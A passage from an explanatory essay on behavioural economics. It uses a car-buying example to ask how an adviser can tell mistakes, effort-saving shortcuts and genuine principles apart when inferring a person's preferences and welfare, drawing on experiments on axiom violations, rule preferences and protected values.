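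The participants then made 33 choices among lotteries the experimenters had selected to produce violations. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, about as often as people who hadn't (24 percent). Finally, participants saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

| Response to a conflict | Axioms (468 conflicts) | Reversed axioms (124 conflicts) |
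| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, since people had more information when they revised. But revising takes effort. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts in place the first time they could revise choices for a given axiom and 40 percent the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where turning down a rule cost $1 and people had more conflicts to resolve, the share rose from 33 to 65 percent. So someone who leaves a conflict in place may be tired rather than satisfied with it.

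Later studies suggest that the result depends on the axiom and on the lotteries. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found that people corrected violations of the real axiom significantly more often than violations of its reversed version for only two of the six axioms. These were transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks X from three options should still pick X when one of the others is removed. For the second axiom, people in the original laboratory study corrected 71 percent of their violations on average, against 17 percent for the reversed version. When Bayle and colleagues repeated the test online with 451 people, the figures were 21 and 7 percent.

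Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the reversed axioms, whose presence may have made the real ones look better by comparison. They also let people revisit all their choices, including those that broke no axiom. About a quarter of the behaviour they observed consisted of violations with a clear interpretation. Roughly 70 percent of these were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the axiom, and only 30 percent were mistakes. However, the study used lotteries for which people might have a good reason to break the axiom, such as avoiding regret at just missing a large prize.

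These experiments test whether people want to be consistent, but the adviser needs more than that to know which car the buyer wants. A buyer who always uses LEX would have nothing to revise. A buyer who takes A one day and B the next could become consistent by always taking A or by always taking B. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that they didn't design their experiment to compare the original lottery choices with the revised ones.

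Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, come closer to what an adviser needs, because they use people's reconsidered choices to measure their preferences better. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered answers were more consistent with almost all the axioms.

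The adviser could show the car buyer a choice of A at k = 1 next to a choice of B at k = 10, point out what each gives up, and ask which the buyer would keep if thinking took no time. It could also put the weights into words: "You would give up one point of safety for one more point each of comfort and price. Is that right?" If the buyer says no, the adviser has a reason to doubt the weights, however well they fit.

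### When a shortcut becomes a principle

The buyer might also endorse the rule instead of the weights. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) tested whether people like to choose by a rule even when it doesn't save them much. Their 324 participants spent a budget on shares in two, three or six companies, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. They made ten of these decisions case by case and ten by designing a single investment rule, such as spending the same amount on every company. They then picked one of the two methods for the last ten problems.

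Two thirds of participants picked the rule. If they had done this to save effort, more of them should have picked it when there were more companies, because deciding case by case took longer. The median time for ten case-by-case decisions rose from 2 minutes 15 seconds with two companies to 3 minutes 5 seconds with six, while designing a rule took about a minute in both cases. But the share who picked the rule was 68 percent with two companies, 64 percent with three and 70 percent with six. Cutting the stakes for some of the laboratory participants made no difference either. People who picked the rule were in no more of a hurry than the others to get through an optional survey at the end.

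Halevy and Mayraz conclude that many people have a genuine preference for rules, but accept that they can't rule out every other motive. Their evidence against effort-saving is weaker than it looks. Even with two companies, the rule saved more than a minute, so most people who wanted to save time would already have picked it. With only about 108 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. About 72 percent of people picked the rule when they could reuse their old one, compared with 63 percent when they had to design a new one. This gap might be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if people were saving effort.

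People can also change their reasons for following a rule. New parents might look only at safety because they are too tired to compare anything else, and later come to believe that a parent shouldn't trade a child's safety for comfort. To tell whether the rule is now one of their values, the adviser needs evidence about why they follow it today, not just how it began.

| What the adviser does | Buyer who is saving effort | Buyer who holds a principle |
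| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes comfort and price effortless to compare | Switches to B | Still takes A |
| Shows how much comfort and money the rule has given up in past choices | Wants to change some of them | Accepts the loss |
| Offers to do all the weighing for them | Accepts | Declines, perhaps even if it costs money to decline |
| Asks what they would do with unlimited time | Would weigh everything | Would follow the same rule |

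None of these tests is decisive by itself. A buyer who distrusts the comfort scores will also keep taking A when comparing becomes effortless. Someone who has followed a shortcut for years may defend it to avoid admitting that they chose badly. The best evidence for a principle is that the buyer keeps to it after seeing a case where it requires a large sacrifice, such as taking a car that is one point safer but nine points worse on everything else. If they do, the adviser should treat the principle as a value, even if weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were a good description of the buyer before they adopted it.

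### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that they would never make certain trades. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the term for values that people refuse to trade off against others, especially money. People with a protected value often say that the amount of harm doesn't matter, so that destroying a small piece of ancient forest is as wrong as destroying a large one. They may also be angry that anyone would propose the trade.

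The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this anger with Kristel and other colleagues in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They had people read about a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital a large sum of money. Readers thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for deliberating.

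A parent may avoid comparing a child's safety with the price of a car because the comparison itself seems wrong. The joint model can represent this avoidance only as very high mental effort, so it would predict that the parent will start comparing once the stakes are high enough or the display makes comparing easy enough. But the parent objects to trading safety for money rather than to the effort of comparing, and higher stakes could make that objection stronger.

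But many protected values give way under closer questioning. When Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to think of cases in which the benefits of breaking their rule might justify it, people became less likely to treat the rule as absolute. A car buyer who says that nothing matters except safety might admit that they wouldn't pay ten times as much to reduce the risk of a fatal crash by one in a billion. Baron and Leshner argue that people often state such values without having thought of the exceptions.

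But admitting an exception in an extreme case doesn't commit the buyer to a rate of exchange in ordinary ones. They may ignore tiny differences in safety but give strict priority to any difference large enough to notice, as the semilexicographic strategy does. The extreme case may also set safety against something else they hold sacred, such as the lives the money could have saved. And people may concede an exception because an experimenter seems to expect it.

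Offers of money provide a better test than hypothetical exceptions. If people refuse a trade only because the offer is too low, a large enough payment should make them more willing to accept. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, surveyed Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that required giving up something they considered sacred. Adding a material benefit made people who treated the value as absolute more opposed to the deal, while a symbolic concession from the other side made them less opposed. Effort-saving can't easily explain that pattern. The deals were hypothetical, but a learner that treated these refusals as a finite weight on the value would recommend the kind of offer these people found insulting.

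### Counting the cost of thinking

The remaining premise, that thinking costs are only obstacles, is wrong. If the adviser tells the buyer to weigh everything before each weekend rental, the buyer gains 0.8 on average from better cars but loses 1.4 in extra time and effort, ending up 0.6 worse off by their own standards. This loss is as real as the loss from an uncomfortable seat, so it would be a mistake to remove λ from the model and call the rest the buyer's welfare.

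But the cost counts only if the buyer has to bear it. There is a difference between deciding for someone and helping them decide.

If an adviser does the arithmetic and names the better car, the buyer gets the extra 0.8 with almost no effort, so the adviser can rank the cars by the weights alone. But the buyer would need to trust the adviser's estimate of those weights, and might also mind not making the decision. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite evidence that people generally dislike having others choose for them.

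An adviser who only helps the buyer decide has to take λ into account. A display that shows the difference on each attribute cuts WADD's extra time over LEX to 5 seconds. With this display, the usual buyer who uses WADD instead of LEX loses 0.5 to the extra time and gains 0.8. Someone with the same weights but λ = 0.5 would lose 2.5 to the same 5 seconds, and would be better off with a direct recommendation or no help at all.

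The adviser shouldn't treat every estimate of λ as a measure of welfare either. The estimate reflects what people expect thinking to cost when they pick a strategy, and they could be wrong. If the usual buyer expects each second to cost 0.1 but it really costs 0.05, weighing everything costs only 0.7 more than LEX and would be worth doing at k = 1. The adviser could have the buyer try weighing everything a few times and then ask whether they would do it again. A high λ can also result from circumstances, such as having two jobs. Time spent thinking is still a real loss for that buyer, but the high λ doesn't mean they care less about getting a good car, and they might prefer more free time to a quicker way of choosing.

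### Judging welfare when choices conflict

Economists disagree about whether an analyst should use a model like this to judge what is good for someone. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a criterion that avoids assumptions about how people think. It counts option X as unambiguously better than Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available. If the person's choices contradict each other, it doesn't rank the options.

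The car buyer usually takes A with the ordinary table and B with an effortless display, so neither car is unambiguously better and the criterion doesn't rank them. It can rule out a third car that scores 4 on safety and 1 on both other attributes, because a buyer using either LEX or WADD would choose A or B instead. But if the buyer ever took the third car by accident, the criterion, applied literally, could no longer rule it out, so the analyst has to allow for slips.

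Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If a record of the buyer's search shows that they never looked at comfort or price, the analyst might discard their choice of A and conclude that B is better. But this buyer decided that looking wasn't worth the trouble, which is different from being confused. An analyst who discarded every choice like this would have to discard much of what people do.

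Others argue that the analyst should use a model of how preferences lead to choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) make this case in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, as do Manzini and Mariotti (2014) in *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality*. A model can sometimes extract a preference from choices that look inconsistent. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option someone hadn't noticed doesn't affect which other options they notice. Suppose a buyer chooses car A from a list of A, B and C, but chooses C once B is removed. The buyer must have noticed B, because removing it changed their choice. They chose A when B was available, so they prefer A to B.

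With the joint model, the analyst can say that B is better than A by 3.0, whichever display the buyer used. This is far more useful than no ranking, but it is only as reliable as the model. If the buyer has a strict priority for safety and took B because the new display distracted them, the model gives a precise figure in favor of the wrong car. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would avoid this error by leaving the two cars unranked.

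The two approaches agree more closely if the analyst counts thinking as part of what the buyer gets. With the ordinary table, the buyer can have car A after 3 seconds or car B after 17, and at k = 1 they usually settle for the quick choice of A. With the effortless display, they can have either car quickly, and they usually take B. The choices then don't contradict each other. Apart from slips, the criterion now implies, as the model does, that an adviser who does the thinking should recommend B, and that a buyer left alone with the ordinary table at k = 1 is right to use the shortcut. But the analyst has to know that the display changed only the effort, and this requires the same evidence about how the buyer decides as the model does.
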